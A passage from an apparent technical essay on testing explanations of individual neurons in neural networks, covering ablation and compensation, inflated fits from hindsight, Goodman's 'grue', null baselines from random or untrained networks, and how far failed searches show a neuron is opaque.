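- **Size of the effect.** Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse the Jacobian as the best straight-line approximation to what later layers do with a small change. A strong firing may be too large for that approximation. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt trained the vector to do this, so it doesn't follow that ordinary neurons behave the same way, but a direction need not have one meaning at every strength.
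- **Noise in the average.** Some text positions contribute very noisy values. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group similar activations, fit a Jacobian to each group and give little weight to the groups with poor readings. Their version finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.
- **Work that has no word.** Preventing the model Claude from using the patterns the J-lens picks out left its fluency, grammar and recall of simple facts intact, Anthropic reports. A neuron that helps with grammar may therefore have an unreadable list of tokens and still do something definite.

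A J-lens reading is a hypothesis about the neuron's effect, which a researcher can test by ablating the neuron (switching it off). If the reading includes "John", ablation should make "John" less likely where the neuron fires.

### Does the "John" neuron have one job or two?

Shone and Dunlap tested their hypotheses about output vectors by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

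The 1% is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, and it concerns what a neuron adds, not what makes it fire. It therefore doesn't mean that only 1% of neurons are polysemantic. The "John" neuron, for example, wouldn't count among the 1%, even though password cracking and the Gospels are unrelated.

Every neuron has one output in this sense, because it adds a single vector whenever it fires, so what matters is whether that vector amounts to one concept. Suppose the positive pole of the cat-and-car neuron sat in a language model and made "whiskers" and "bumper" more likely together. It would add two concepts whenever it fired, and later layers would have to use the context to work out which one applied. Later layers don't have to do this for the "John" neuron, because the same token is right in both places.

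The evidence so far suggests that the neuron's only effect is to promote "John". That explanation is incomplete because it doesn't predict when the neuron fires. If the neuron also fires where the first name of Lennon or Keats belongs, "promotes 'John' when a famous John is the answer" describes both its input and its output. If it doesn't fire there, the input needs an "A or B" hypothesis, with the password cracker and the Gospel as separate conditions, even though a single description is enough for the output. Ablation could still reveal a second effect. For example, switching the neuron off might lower "John" in both settings but also lower "apostle" in the Gospel text.

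### When ablation shows little

Setting the snow neuron to zero noticeably lowered a vision network's accuracy on ski resorts. In language models, ablating a single neuron often changes very little. This could mean that the model doesn't use the neuron or that other units make up for the loss.

Removing a neuron may have little effect for two reasons. One is redundancy, where several neurons already perform the same function. The other is compensation in the strict sense, where later neurons change their activations in response to the loss. Suppose "John" leads the next-best token by 5 points in the model's scores, and the neuron under test normally contributes 1 of those points. In the compensation column below, later neurons restore 0.8 of that point when that neuron is removed.

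| Test | Redundancy | Compensation | Neuron has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the neuron and read the answer | still "John" | still "John" | still "John" |
| Ablate the neuron and measure the lead | falls by 1 | falls by 0.2 | no change |
| Ablate it, but hold later activations at their original values | falls by 1 | falls by 1 | no change |

The answer alone can't distinguish the three cases, so a researcher should measure scores or probabilities on the tokens where the neuron fires. If it fires on one token in a thousand and ablation raises the loss by 0.5 on those tokens, the average loss over all text rises by only 0.0005, which is easy to dismiss.

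Holding later activations fixed isolates a neuron's direct effect on the output by stopping later neurons from responding. But it also hides any effect the neuron has through those later neurons. An early neuron's effect may be entirely indirect, so it is better to measure the change in activation of the neurons that receive its output.

Because neurons can be redundant, researchers should ablate them in groups. Suppose "John" leads by 5 points and ten neurons each contribute one point to it. Removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged, but removing six puts "John" behind by 1. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Arora and colleagues found that about a hundred neurons are enough to control whether Llama 3.1 8B chooses a singular or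 a plural verb. Researchers should choose the group in advance, for example by what the J-lens shows for each neuron, and compare it with random groups of the same size. Otherwise they can keep adding neurons until the answer changes.

Ablating a single neuron may be even less informative in larger models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater total number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so each neuron probably matters less on average.

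Researchers can also push a neuron's output up instead of removing it, which avoids the problem of backups. *Neuron Persona Library* documents an experiment that pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down while asking the model who it was. In about 4% of the replies, the model identified itself as something other than an AI, including a smallpox virus when one neuron was pushed up. A language model sorted the replies, and no person checked its labels. The pushes were also at least half as large as the typical residual stream, so the replies show what a vector can do at that strength, which may have little to do with the neuron's role in ordinary text.

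A large, specific effect from ablating a neuron is good evidence that the model uses it, but a small effect can have several causes. One is compensation, which can be tested, so a researcher who appeals to it should say where the missing effect ought to appear. The claim that the model uses the neuron is unsupported on the text tested if the neuron has no direct effect, the neurons that read its output don't respond to the ablation, and ablating it together with its likely backups has no more effect than ablating the backups alone.

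## Guarding against explanations that would fit anything

Few neurons will ever get the months of work that Cammarata and colleagues put into the curve detectors. For most, the only evidence is a description that a person or a language model wrote after looking at the firings. Because an explainer nearly always produces some description, one that fits is weak evidence until we know how often the same procedure would produce an equally good one for a unit with nothing to explain.

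### How hindsight inflates success

Suppose a neuron's top examples are the words "harbour", "queue", "stamp", "gate" and "invoice". "Ships" fits only the first. "Travel" fits the first four, if the stamp is in a passport. "Things people deal with when they or their goods are on the move" fits all five. The explainer was free to widen the concept because nobody had asked for one before showing the words. Given five other words, the explainer would have widened some other concept to fit them and been just as satisfied with it.

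Automated explainers also produce explanations that would fit almost anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) shows a unit that fires on the letters "lat" in all its top examples, which include "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. The explainer, a large Llama model, described the unit as "common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". That description covers a large part of any English text and misses the simple rule that the unit fires on "lat".

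Explainers also consider several descriptions and keep the best. If one description has a chance p of fitting a meaningless unit, the chance that at least one of n independent descriptions fits is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05 and n = 20, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 25 candidates, the number Choi and colleagues' explainer writes for each neuron, it would be about 72%.

Breadth and number make each other worse. In the table below, a unit's ten top examples are in effect ten random tokens. A description passes if it fits at least eight of them, following the SoLU raters' 80% rule.

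| Share of all tokens the description covers | Chance that it passes | Chance that at least one of 20 independent descriptions passes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 68% |
| 70% | 38% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 93% | over 99.9% |

In practice, candidate explanations are rarely independent. "Travel" and "journeys" pass or fail together, so testing 20 descriptions like these gives fewer than 20 separate chances of a lucky fit. But a person may also think of a dozen ideas in a minute and drop them without writing any down. A program that records its candidates can correct for their number, for instance by requiring a fit that would occur by chance only 0.25% of the time (5% divided by 20). This correction is usually impossible for a person's ideas because nobody knows how many were considered.

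A simpler solution is to test the winning description on new examples. If the unit is meaningless, that description has only a 5% chance of fitting a second random sample, so the chance that the unit passes both rounds is 0.64 × 0.05, or about 3%. But Llama 3.1 8B has more than 900,000 poles. If all of them were meaningless, more than 27,000 would still get convincing descriptions, and a paper that prints its ten best examples could draw all ten from these.

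### Goodman's "grue"

An old puzzle in philosophy shows that some of the difficulty would remain even if explainers never cheated. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds dug up after that date.

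It is easy to write a description that fits the recorded firings of a neuron or learned feature but is wrong elsewhere. Bricken and colleagues checked their Arabic-script feature on 40 million tokens. The description "fires on Arabic script in those 40 million tokens and on chess notation everywhere else" would have got the same score as "fires on Arabic script". Some description of this kind exists for any set of firings, so a good fit to past firings is never enough to show that a description is right.

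Testing predictions on new inputs rules out the chess version at once, since it only takes running the model on a page of chess notation. A stubborn defender could then move the boundary to include that page and put something else beyond it. No finite amount of data excludes every such description, so we also need a rule that counts each repair against the description.

That rule is a penalty for length. Suppose a sample of 1,000 tokens contains ten firings, and someone "explains" them by listing their positions. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten positions out of 1,000, so the list takes about 78 bits. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a description much longer than 80 letters saves nothing over the list, even if it predicts every firing. For 1,000 firings among a million tokens, the list takes about 11,400 bits, and a description of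 several sentences can easily save more bits than it uses. The hard-to-vary score from Ayonrinde and Jaburi applies the same trade-off between length and accuracy.

Goodman saw that a description's length depends on vocabulary. Suppose "grue" means green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise, and "bleen" means blue if examined before that date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with these two words would need a longer description for "green", which they would define as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Goodman's answer was to prefer words with a long record of successful predictions. For neurons, the vocabulary should be settled before anyone looks at the firings. Otherwise an explainer could define "glorp" as whatever the neuron responds to, and "fires on glorp" would be the shortest description.

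But a description shouldn't be rejected merely because it looks like "grue". Neuron 221 in the BERT study seemed to have different meanings in different datasets. "One thing in Quora questions and another in Wikipedia" is a very grue-like description, but it is closer to the truth than anything a researcher would have written from one dataset. The researcher would have needed text from the other dataset to discover this.

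### Neurons against random directions

New examples protect against luck. They don't help if almost any unit, meaningful or not, has top examples that really do resemble each other. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported exactly that. They took images that the network had not trained on and picked those with the highest value of

φ(x) · v

where φ(x) is the list of activations in a layer. If v has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere, the result is a single neuron's activation. They compared this with a random v, which mixes all the neurons. In a network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet, a network for photographs, the top images for random directions seemed to share as much as those for neurons. They concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations and not in individual neurons.

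They judged the images by eye and gave no score. Their captions also show how flexible a concept can become. One caption describes a random direction as "sensitive to upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke", which fits 0, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8 in most people's handwriting. The images above this caption are mostly fives.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) called this view the default assumption and tested it with a fixed vocabulary. They assembled images in which people had marked the regions that show each of 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects. For each unit, they took the 0.5% of image locations where its activation was highest and compared them with the regions marked for every concept. A unit counted as a detector if its best intersection over union with any concept was above 0.04. They then rotated the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained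 on scenes, which replaces each of its 256 units with a random mixture of all of them.

Rotation destroys no information, because the next layer could undo it. If interpretable directions were common, the rotated units should have matched about as many concepts as the original units, but they matched 80% fewer. Partial rotations reduced the number less than full ones. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks and found a drop in both. When they retrained the later layers of one network on top of the rotated units, its accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without rotation, so the network performed almost as well with units that matched far fewer concepts.

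The threshold of 0.04 is low, since an overlap of 8% is enough to pass it when the firing region and the concept cover equal areas. Bau and colleagues also compared every unit with 1,197 concepts and kept the best match, which is the multiple-candidates problem on a large scale. But they used the same concepts and threshold for the rotated units, so neither weakness can explain the difference between the rotated units and the neurons.

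The two groups disagreed because Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the top images, whereas Bau and colleagues counted every strong firing and every appearance of the concept in the whole dataset. This difference matters in one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, where the top images for a rotated unit that best matched "head" looked highly consistent, but the unit's score across the dataset was lower than those images suggested. As in BERT, the strongest examples of a random direction can resemble each other even if its other firings don't. The freedom to invent a caption afterwards may also have made the random directions seem more interpretable, but it can't explain the "head" unit, because the concept was the same in both comparisons.

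With a fixed vocabulary, a neuron that matches an ordinary concept missing from the list counts as uninterpretable. Raters judged both human descriptions and automatic labels for neurons that people had been able to describe. In the lowest layer, they accepted 82% of the human descriptions but only 37% of the automatic labels, partly because the list had few words for simple shapes and textures. In the highest of the five layers, they accepted 91% and 71%. The 80% drop is therefore a drop in matches to listed concepts, and some rotated units may have matched something that wasn't on the list.

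### Units from networks that have learned nothing

A rotated layer still contains everything the network learned. To find out what training itself contributes, Heap and colleagues took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of each:

- the normal trained model
- the model with every weight replaced by random numbers of matching average and spread
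- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the start)
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model received new random noise in place of each token's embedding

For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 randomly chosen units and then used the descriptions to judge whether marked tokens were real firings. The score is the probability of ranking a real firing above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, and only the control was near 0.5. But in the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones.

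The descriptions of the random networks' units may have been accurate. Many of these units fire on one token, such as "papers", "trainers" or "tasks". A network with random weights still preserves some information about which token it received, and a sparse autoencoder can detect it. The description "fires on 'papers'" is then true, short and reliable on new text, but the behavior it describes doesn't come from training.

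Heap and colleagues did manage to separate the trained networks from the randomised ones by measuring how widely each unit's activation spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, while in the randomised models it stayed low. They accept that sparse autoencoders may well find learned features in trained models, but argue that a high average score doesn't prove it. They cite Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model as a case where automated scores did distinguish trained from random, though this is true only of the test on a unit's effects, not the one on its activations.

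Two papers from 2026 took this further, with results that seem to conflict. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and made parts of the autoencoder random. In one version, each output direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Its units scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. But this version was only partly random. A direction can meet the constraint and still have a cosine of 0.6 with some freely learned direction, whereas two unrelated directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training could also freely adjust when each unit fired.

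The more relevant comparison for explaining firings is the version with random input weights, where only the firing thresholds and output directions could learn. Only about 30% of its units scored above 0.7. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found a similar weakness in random units. An autoencoder with random weights, adjusted to have as many units active at once as the trained one, scored 0.694, while the trained one scored 0.790. Repeating the measurement changed these scores by only about 0.01, so the gap is real. But 0.694 would seem respectable in a paper that reported no baseline.

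Chanin also shuffled the trained autoencoder's output directions, so that each unit fired as before but contributed an unrelated direction to the output. The score stayed at 0.790. A test of when units fire cannot detect this kind of damage, however good the descriptions are.

All three papers tested learned units. For neurons, the matching null baseline would be the neurons of an untrained network with the same architecture, described and scored in the same way. Some of those neurons will probably also have decent single-token descriptions, because a random network preserves traces of its input tokens.

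### The dead salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and a harder one. Correcting for the number of tests removes results due to luck, but not an effect that is far above chance and just as large in a random network.

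Méloux and colleagues propose running the entire method on B null networks and calculating

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

Suppose a neuron's best description scores 0.60, and 7 of 99 neurons from untrained networks score at least as high. Then p = 8/100, or 0.08, and the neuron's score isn't clearly above the baseline. The untrained neurons must get the same treatment as the neuron being tested, so if the explainer wrote 25 descriptions for that neuron and kept the best, it has to do the same for each of the 99. With 20 untrained neurons, the lowest possible p is 1/21, just under 0.05.

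They tried the test on linear probes. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews better than guessing, but no layer did clearly better than 100 randomly reset copies of BERT. A probe can still detect words like "awful" through random layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. For the locations of places, in a small Pythia model, the last layers clearly beat a version with random layers, although much of the information was already in the embeddings. The baseline was useful because it removed or weakened some findings without removing all of them.

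A null network isn't the only choice, and each baseline answers a different question.

| Baseline | What beating it shows |
|---|---|
| The neuron's activations, shuffled among the tokens | The description fits better than luck |
| Another neuron's description | The description is specific to this neuron |
| Neurons of an untrained network | Training contributed to the pattern |
| Random directions in the same layer | The pattern is clearer in neurons than in arbitrary mixtures |

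Shuffled activations are the easiest baseline to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve equations from physics, found that every concept passed this test. Real activations vary smoothly across space and shuffled ones don't, so any smooth concept fits the real ones better. The study instead compared each network with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations, and required a score higher than 95% of the scores from those networks. In language, shuffling would break the link between a word and its usual activation, so even the "papers" unit from a random network would pass.

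Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always work either, because two explanations can be equally simple. A new intervention is then more useful than an argument about which is neater. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a small system that copies its input to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. "The output comes through A" and "the output comes through B" are equally simple, and each accounts for everything the system normally does. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 shows that A matters, and doing the same with B shows that B matters too.

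### The safeguards, in order

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research*, argued that the field relied too much on intuition and that this had already produced illusory progress. Their case studies were single neurons and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a decision. They wanted researchers to keep using intuition, but to turn it into hypotheses that a test could refute. In a separate paper that year, they tested the idea that networks need neurons that respond mainly to one class. They trained an image classifier to have much less of this selectivity, and it lost no accuracy.

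Elhage and colleagues note that researchers also responded to sceptics by studying a few neurons, such as the curve detectors, in extreme detail. The following steps take much less work.

1. Blind the rater. Someone who judges whether a unit is interpretable shouldn't know whether it is a neuron, a random direction or a unit from an untrained network. The SoLU raters and Bricken and colleagues' annotator worked blind. Zhou and colleagues' raters didn't know whether a person or a program had written a label. Blinding prevents favouritism, but a blind rater who sees the firings first can still stretch a concept to fit them.

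2. Fix the description before testing it. This includes the exclusions and the pass mark, as in the example of the neuron that fires on "to". The explainer should also record how many candidates it considered. Automated methods do part of this by design, because the simulator receives a finished text that the explainer can no longer adjust. The same rule applies to new accounts of old puzzles such as the cat-and-car neuron.

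3. Test on held-out data. Choosing among candidates uses up data just as writing them does, so a careful test needs one sample for writing, another for choosing and a third for the reported score. The samples should come from different documents, and preferably from different datasets. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) compares each neuron's activations on images of its proposed concept with those on other images. For some neurons the difference was not statistically significant, and the paper marks these in its results.

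4. Include null baselines and put them through the whole procedure. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this with random sentences and random directions, and the experiments on random transformers and autoencoders did it for learned units. The scorer needs a check as well. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines the test items that public tools use to score descriptions. On one set, a rule based on a simple count scored 0.935 and a rule that checked for a mark at one fixed position scored 0.994, without using the description at all. The researchers picked that position after seeing the items, so 0.994 is itself a product of hindsight, but the items clearly gave the answers away. Pairing descriptions with the wrong neurons, as Huang and colleagues did, would expose a scorer that relies on such clues.

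5. Mix the top examples of two neurons. The researcher takes ten examples from each, shuffles them and presents them to the explainer as one neuron. The share of mixtures for which the explainer still reports a single concept is its false-alarm rate.

The mixing test is the most direct check for flexible concepts, because the right answer for a mixture is known to be "two things". Suppose an explainer reports a single concept for 90% of neurons that have one, and also for 30% of mixtures. If half the neurons in a layer have one function and half have two, a report of a single concept is right 75% of the time (0.45 out of 0.60). If the explainer reported a single concept for only 5% of mixtures, it would be right about 95% of the time. Both explainers produce fluent descriptions, so nobody can tell them apart without the test.

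It makes sense to include pairs at several levels of similarity. Almost any explainer would detect a mixture of a neuron for Arabic script and one for football scores, but a single concept may correctly describe two neurons that both fire on sport. It also makes sense to hide the pairs among ordinary neurons so that the explainer can't identify the test cases.

Some existing experiments come close to this. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked a judge to tell one neuron's examples from another's, which measures the same ability in a different way. Rott Shaham and colleagues' synthetic "A or B" neurons also have two known triggers. A random direction is a harsher test because it mixes hundreds of neurons, but it is less informative because there is no correct list of concepts to compare with the explainer's answer.

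A researcher can also run the reverse test, splitting one neuron's examples into two sets and asking the explainer whether both came from the same neuron. Without this check, an explainer that has learned to look for mixtures may start to report two concepts where there is only one.

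## When no hypothesis is found: not yet explained, or opaque?

For many neurons, no description found so far passes strict tests. These neurons are unexplained, but calling one opaque makes the much stronger claim that no short description of its firing would be good enough. Lee and colleagues attribute OpenAI's many failures to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL partly to neurons with no simple function and partly to the method, but we can't tell from a single failed search which is responsible.

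### How much a failed search shows

Suppose a researcher believes that 70 of every 100 neurons in a layer have a short, adequate description, and searches with a method that finds 60% of the descriptions that exist. The method succeeds on 42 neurons and fails on 58, of which 28 have a description it missed and 30 have none. After a failure, the chance that a description exists is 28/58, or about 0.48. A method that finds 95% of existing descriptions would miss 3.5 of the 70, so the chance after a failure would be 3.5/33.5, or about 0.10.

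In general, if p is the chance before the search and w is the method's power (the share of existing descriptions that it finds), then

P(description exists | search fails) = p(1 − w) / (p(1 − w) + 1 − p)

The starting figure of 0.7 is only an assumption, and people who start with a different figure will draw different conclusions from the same failure. After the weaker method fails, someone who started at 0.9 should be at 0.78, and someone who started at 0.3 should be at 0.15. A failure of the stronger method would bring them to 0.31 and 0.02, so even the first person would think the neuron is probably opaque.

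The formula assumes that the method never produces a passing description for an opaque neuron, but the experiments with null baselines make this doubtful. If the weaker method produced passing descriptions for 30% of opaque neurons, it would fail on only 21 of the 30. After a failure, the chance that the neuron is explainable would then be 28/49, or 0.57. A method's failures are therefore weaker evidence of opacity if it sometimes produces passing descriptions for opaque neurons.

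Searching again helps only if the new search could find what the old one missed. If a neuron starts with a 70% chance of having an explanation, and two independent searches with 60% power both find nothing, that chance falls to 27%. But the same explainer, given the same top examples, will mostly miss the same descriptions.

### Measuring power on functions with known answers

To measure a method's power, researchers need units whose function they already know. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built *FIND*, a benchmark of more than 2,000 such functions. An explainer can run each function on inputs it chooses but can't see the code. Most of the functions take numbers or strings of letters. The ones most like neurons score how strongly a word is associated with one concept, such as plants and botany, or with either of two concepts.

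The best explainer tested was an agent built on GPT-4. For one function, it found that "car" and "bus" scored about 0.98, "bicycle" 0.41, and "boat" and "airplane" almost zero. It concluded that the function responds to ground transport vehicles, which is close to the true answer, road transport. But the agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It tended to start by testing common words such as "apple" and "dog", which are no help in identifying a function that responds to arachnids. It could also miss small exceptions, such as the one region excluded by a function that otherwise names any country's capital.

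On the concept functions, the agent's score rose from 0.56 to 0.89 when it started with ten example words, two related to the concept and eight unrelated. GPT-4 scored just as well from the examples alone, without running experiments, so the examples accounted for the whole improvement. Experiments did help with functions that map one thing to another, such as gemstones to colours.

These scores overstate how often the agent finds the right concept. In the benchmark, another language model reads a description and picks which of three words fits it, so a useless description would score about 1/3. If every description were either perfect or useless, a score of 0.56 would mean that the agent had found about a third of the concepts, and 0.89 would mean about five in six. Scores also depend on how strict the test is. On the string functions, the same agent scored 0.82 on this kind of test but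 only 0.23 when it had to write code that reproduced the outputs exactly.

Atkinson and Feucht describe another method from 2023, Summarize and Score, in which a language model summarises the short phrases that activate a unit most. It identified 88% of known functions, but only about 67% when its developers added a lot of noise or restricted the text it could draw on. Atkinson and Feucht suspect these figures are inflated, because the phrases came from the same dataset as the functions.

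The last column below applies the formula to these results, again starting from 0.7.

| Method and test | Approximate power | Chance that a description exists after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 agent, concept functions, no examples | 1/3 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 agent, all functions | 52% | 0.53 |
| Summarize and Score, noisy units or restricted text | 67% | 0.44 |
| GPT-4 agent, concept functions, ten examples | 5/6 | 0.28 |
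| Summarize and Score, normal conditions | 88% | 0.22 |

OpenAI had earlier written a smaller set of 19 "neuron puzzles", invented firing patterns with known explanations. Lee and colleagues scored the similarity of GPT-4's answers to the true ones and got averages of about 0.86, where 1 means identical. These scores can't be converted into power. On the same measure, GPT-3.5's descriptions of random GPT-2 XL neurons scored 0.82 to 0.85 against OpenAI's, and most of those neurons had no good description at all. A success rate would be easier to use, but 19 puzzles would give only a rough one. If an explainer solved 15 of them, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 92%, and the chance that a neuron has an explanation the explainer failed to find could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.16.

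People built all these test functions from concepts they already had. A method's power on real neurons is probably lower, since some neurons may respond to things that nobody would think to include in a benchmark. Language models have also improved greatly since 2023, so a researcher using a current explainer should measure its power instead of relying on these figures.

### Why nobody can prove opacity in general

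A single good description proves that a neuron isn't opaque, but we have no comparable way to prove that a neuron is opaque, because no procedure can compute, for every possible pattern, the length of its shortest description.

If a program could do this for any record of firings, someone could write a second program that goes through all possible records in order, runs the first program on each, and prints the first record whose shortest description is longer than a million bits. Such a record exists because there are more possible records than descriptions of up to a million bits. But the second program might take up only 100,000 bits, and it is a complete description of the record it prints. The record would then have a description shorter than its shortest one, so the first program can't exist.

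Considering only descriptions that are short and quick to check doesn't avoid this problem. There are finitely many of them, but there are more than 10¹⁴⁰ strings of 100 letters and spaces, so nobody could try them all. The weights of the network up to a neuron describe it completely, but that description is far too long to help anyone. A researcher can therefore report that a neuron has no known short description after searches of a stated power, and can look for other evidence about whether there is a pattern to describe.

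### Can people predict the neuron without words?

If people can predict when a neuron fires, there is a pattern, even if no one has managed to state it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people could make such predictions for 767 units in nine vision models. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit most strongly and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images activated it more. About 30 people judged each unit, and nobody asked them to describe what it responded to.

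With photographs as examples, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. We would expect the same score if they knew the answer in 60% of cases and guessed in the rest. But the two new images were the most strongly and most weakly activating ones the researchers could find, so a vague rule such as "contains an animal" could be enough to tell them apart.

The researchers repeated the test on two of the models with less extreme images. Performance dropped sharply even when the new images came from the 99th percentile of activation, and units that were easy in the original test didn't necessarily stay easy. The drop could occur because a unit responds to one thing when it fires strongly and another when it fires moderately, so that the examples are no guide to the new images. The researchers found no separate peaks in the activations, but two functions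 might not produce separate peaks if their activation strengths overlap.

A low score can have several causes. The participants were crowd workers who couldn't run experiments and might not recognise a pattern that a botanist would. Zimmermann and colleagues accept that a better way of explaining units could exist, and that their results don't rule out features spread over many units. When they showed participants images generated to activate the unit instead of photographs, scores fell for every model, although the units were of the same kind. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from how researchers present a unit.

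Having people judge every unit in GoogLeNet, one of the nine models, would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, introduced an automatic score that correlates well with people's results. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) also automates the forced choice and applies it to directions as well as single neurons. If a neuron scores poorly but a direction that includes it scores well, the neuron may be part of a pattern that is clear only across several neurons.

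Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used a similar test for text. They showed a judge five short passages. Four activated a unit to a similar degree, and the fifth, the intruder, activated other units but not this one. The judge had to pick out the intruder, and a random guess would be right 20% of the time. The units were directions learned by sparse autoencoders on a small language model, but the same test would work on either pole of a neuron.

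The researchers judged 56 units themselves and found the intruder 65% of the time. They scored above 80% on a third of the units and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with theirs at about 0.85, though the researchers generally did slightly better. An automatic method that needs less compute, comparing passages with a small text-embedding model, scored close to chance on most of the same material. Anyone who had used only that method might have concluded that the units were uninterpretable.

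Paulo and Belrose conclude that a unit is interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell firings from non-firings, even if the meaning doesn't fit into a sentence. This definition requires prediction but not description, so it separates a failure to find words from a failure to find a pattern. However, a person's intuition is harder to pass on or check than a sentence.

Even a high score doesn't show that the unit has only one function. Suppose a unit has two equally common and unrelated functions, A and B, and the judge can recognise both. The four passages that activate the unit divide as follows:

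- All four belong to the same function in 1/8 of cases, and the intruder is obvious.
- They divide two and two in 3/8 of cases, and the intruder is the only passage without a partner.
- They divide three and one in 1/2 of cases, and the judge has to guess between the odd one and the intruder.

The expected score is 1/8 + 3/8 + 1/4, or 75%, above the average Paulo and Belrose report. With eight equally common functions, the expected score would fall to about 32%, even though each function might be easy to describe.

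### Does the pattern recur in other training runs?

Finding similar neurons in other networks can also be evidence that an unexplained neuron represents a feature. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neurons across language models trained from five different random starting points. They ran the models on 100 million tokens and correlated the activations of every pair of neurons from different models. To allow for chance, they subtracted each neuron's highest correlation with random mixtures of another model's neurons.

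Only 1% to 5% of neurons had a consistent counterpart in the other models, and these usually had a clear interpretation. An unexplained neuron that recurs is therefore a good candidate for a more careful search. Failure to recur is much weaker evidence, because at least 95% of neurons don't recur, and many of them may well have descriptions. Another network might divide the same feature among several neurons, or combine it with something else.

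Prediction and recurrence are more informative together than separately.

| Can people predict the firings? | Does the neuron recur? | Likely explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The explainer missed a pattern that people can see | Ask successful judges what they looked for, and test their answers |
| Yes | No | The pattern is specific to this network, or the network divides features differently | Compare it with neurons from untrained networks, and look for matching directions in other networks |
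| No | Yes | Training reliably produces something that the judges don't recognise | Consult specialists, run experiments and study the weights |
| No | No | The neuron has many functions, is part of a wider code or does nothing useful | Test groups of neurons and directions, and ablate them |

### Neurons that fire when something is missing

Sometimes a neuron has a simple explanation that its top examples don't reveal. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, studied vision neurons that a concept suppresses. Such a neuron might receive positive input from one concept and negative input from another, so that it fires when the first is present and the second is absent. Its top examples will show the first concept but not the second, because any image that contains the second produces a weaker activation.

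In a small test case, the researchers trained a network to decide whether an image contained a green pixel. One of its outputs was high when there was no green pixel. The patches that most activated this output showed red and blue pixels, which suggests the wrong explanation. The patches that activated it least showed the green pixel.

To test whether larger networks have such neurons, they took the 100 images that most activated each neuron in a late layer and pasted a small patch into one corner. In the network VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch and 2.68 with a random one, so covering part of the image made little difference. With a patch from the images that activated the neuron least, it fell to 0.94. In ResNet-50, it fell from 0.18 to 0.03. One neuron important for recognising Border Collies responded to the breed's features and was suppressed by those of the Leonberger,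 another breed.

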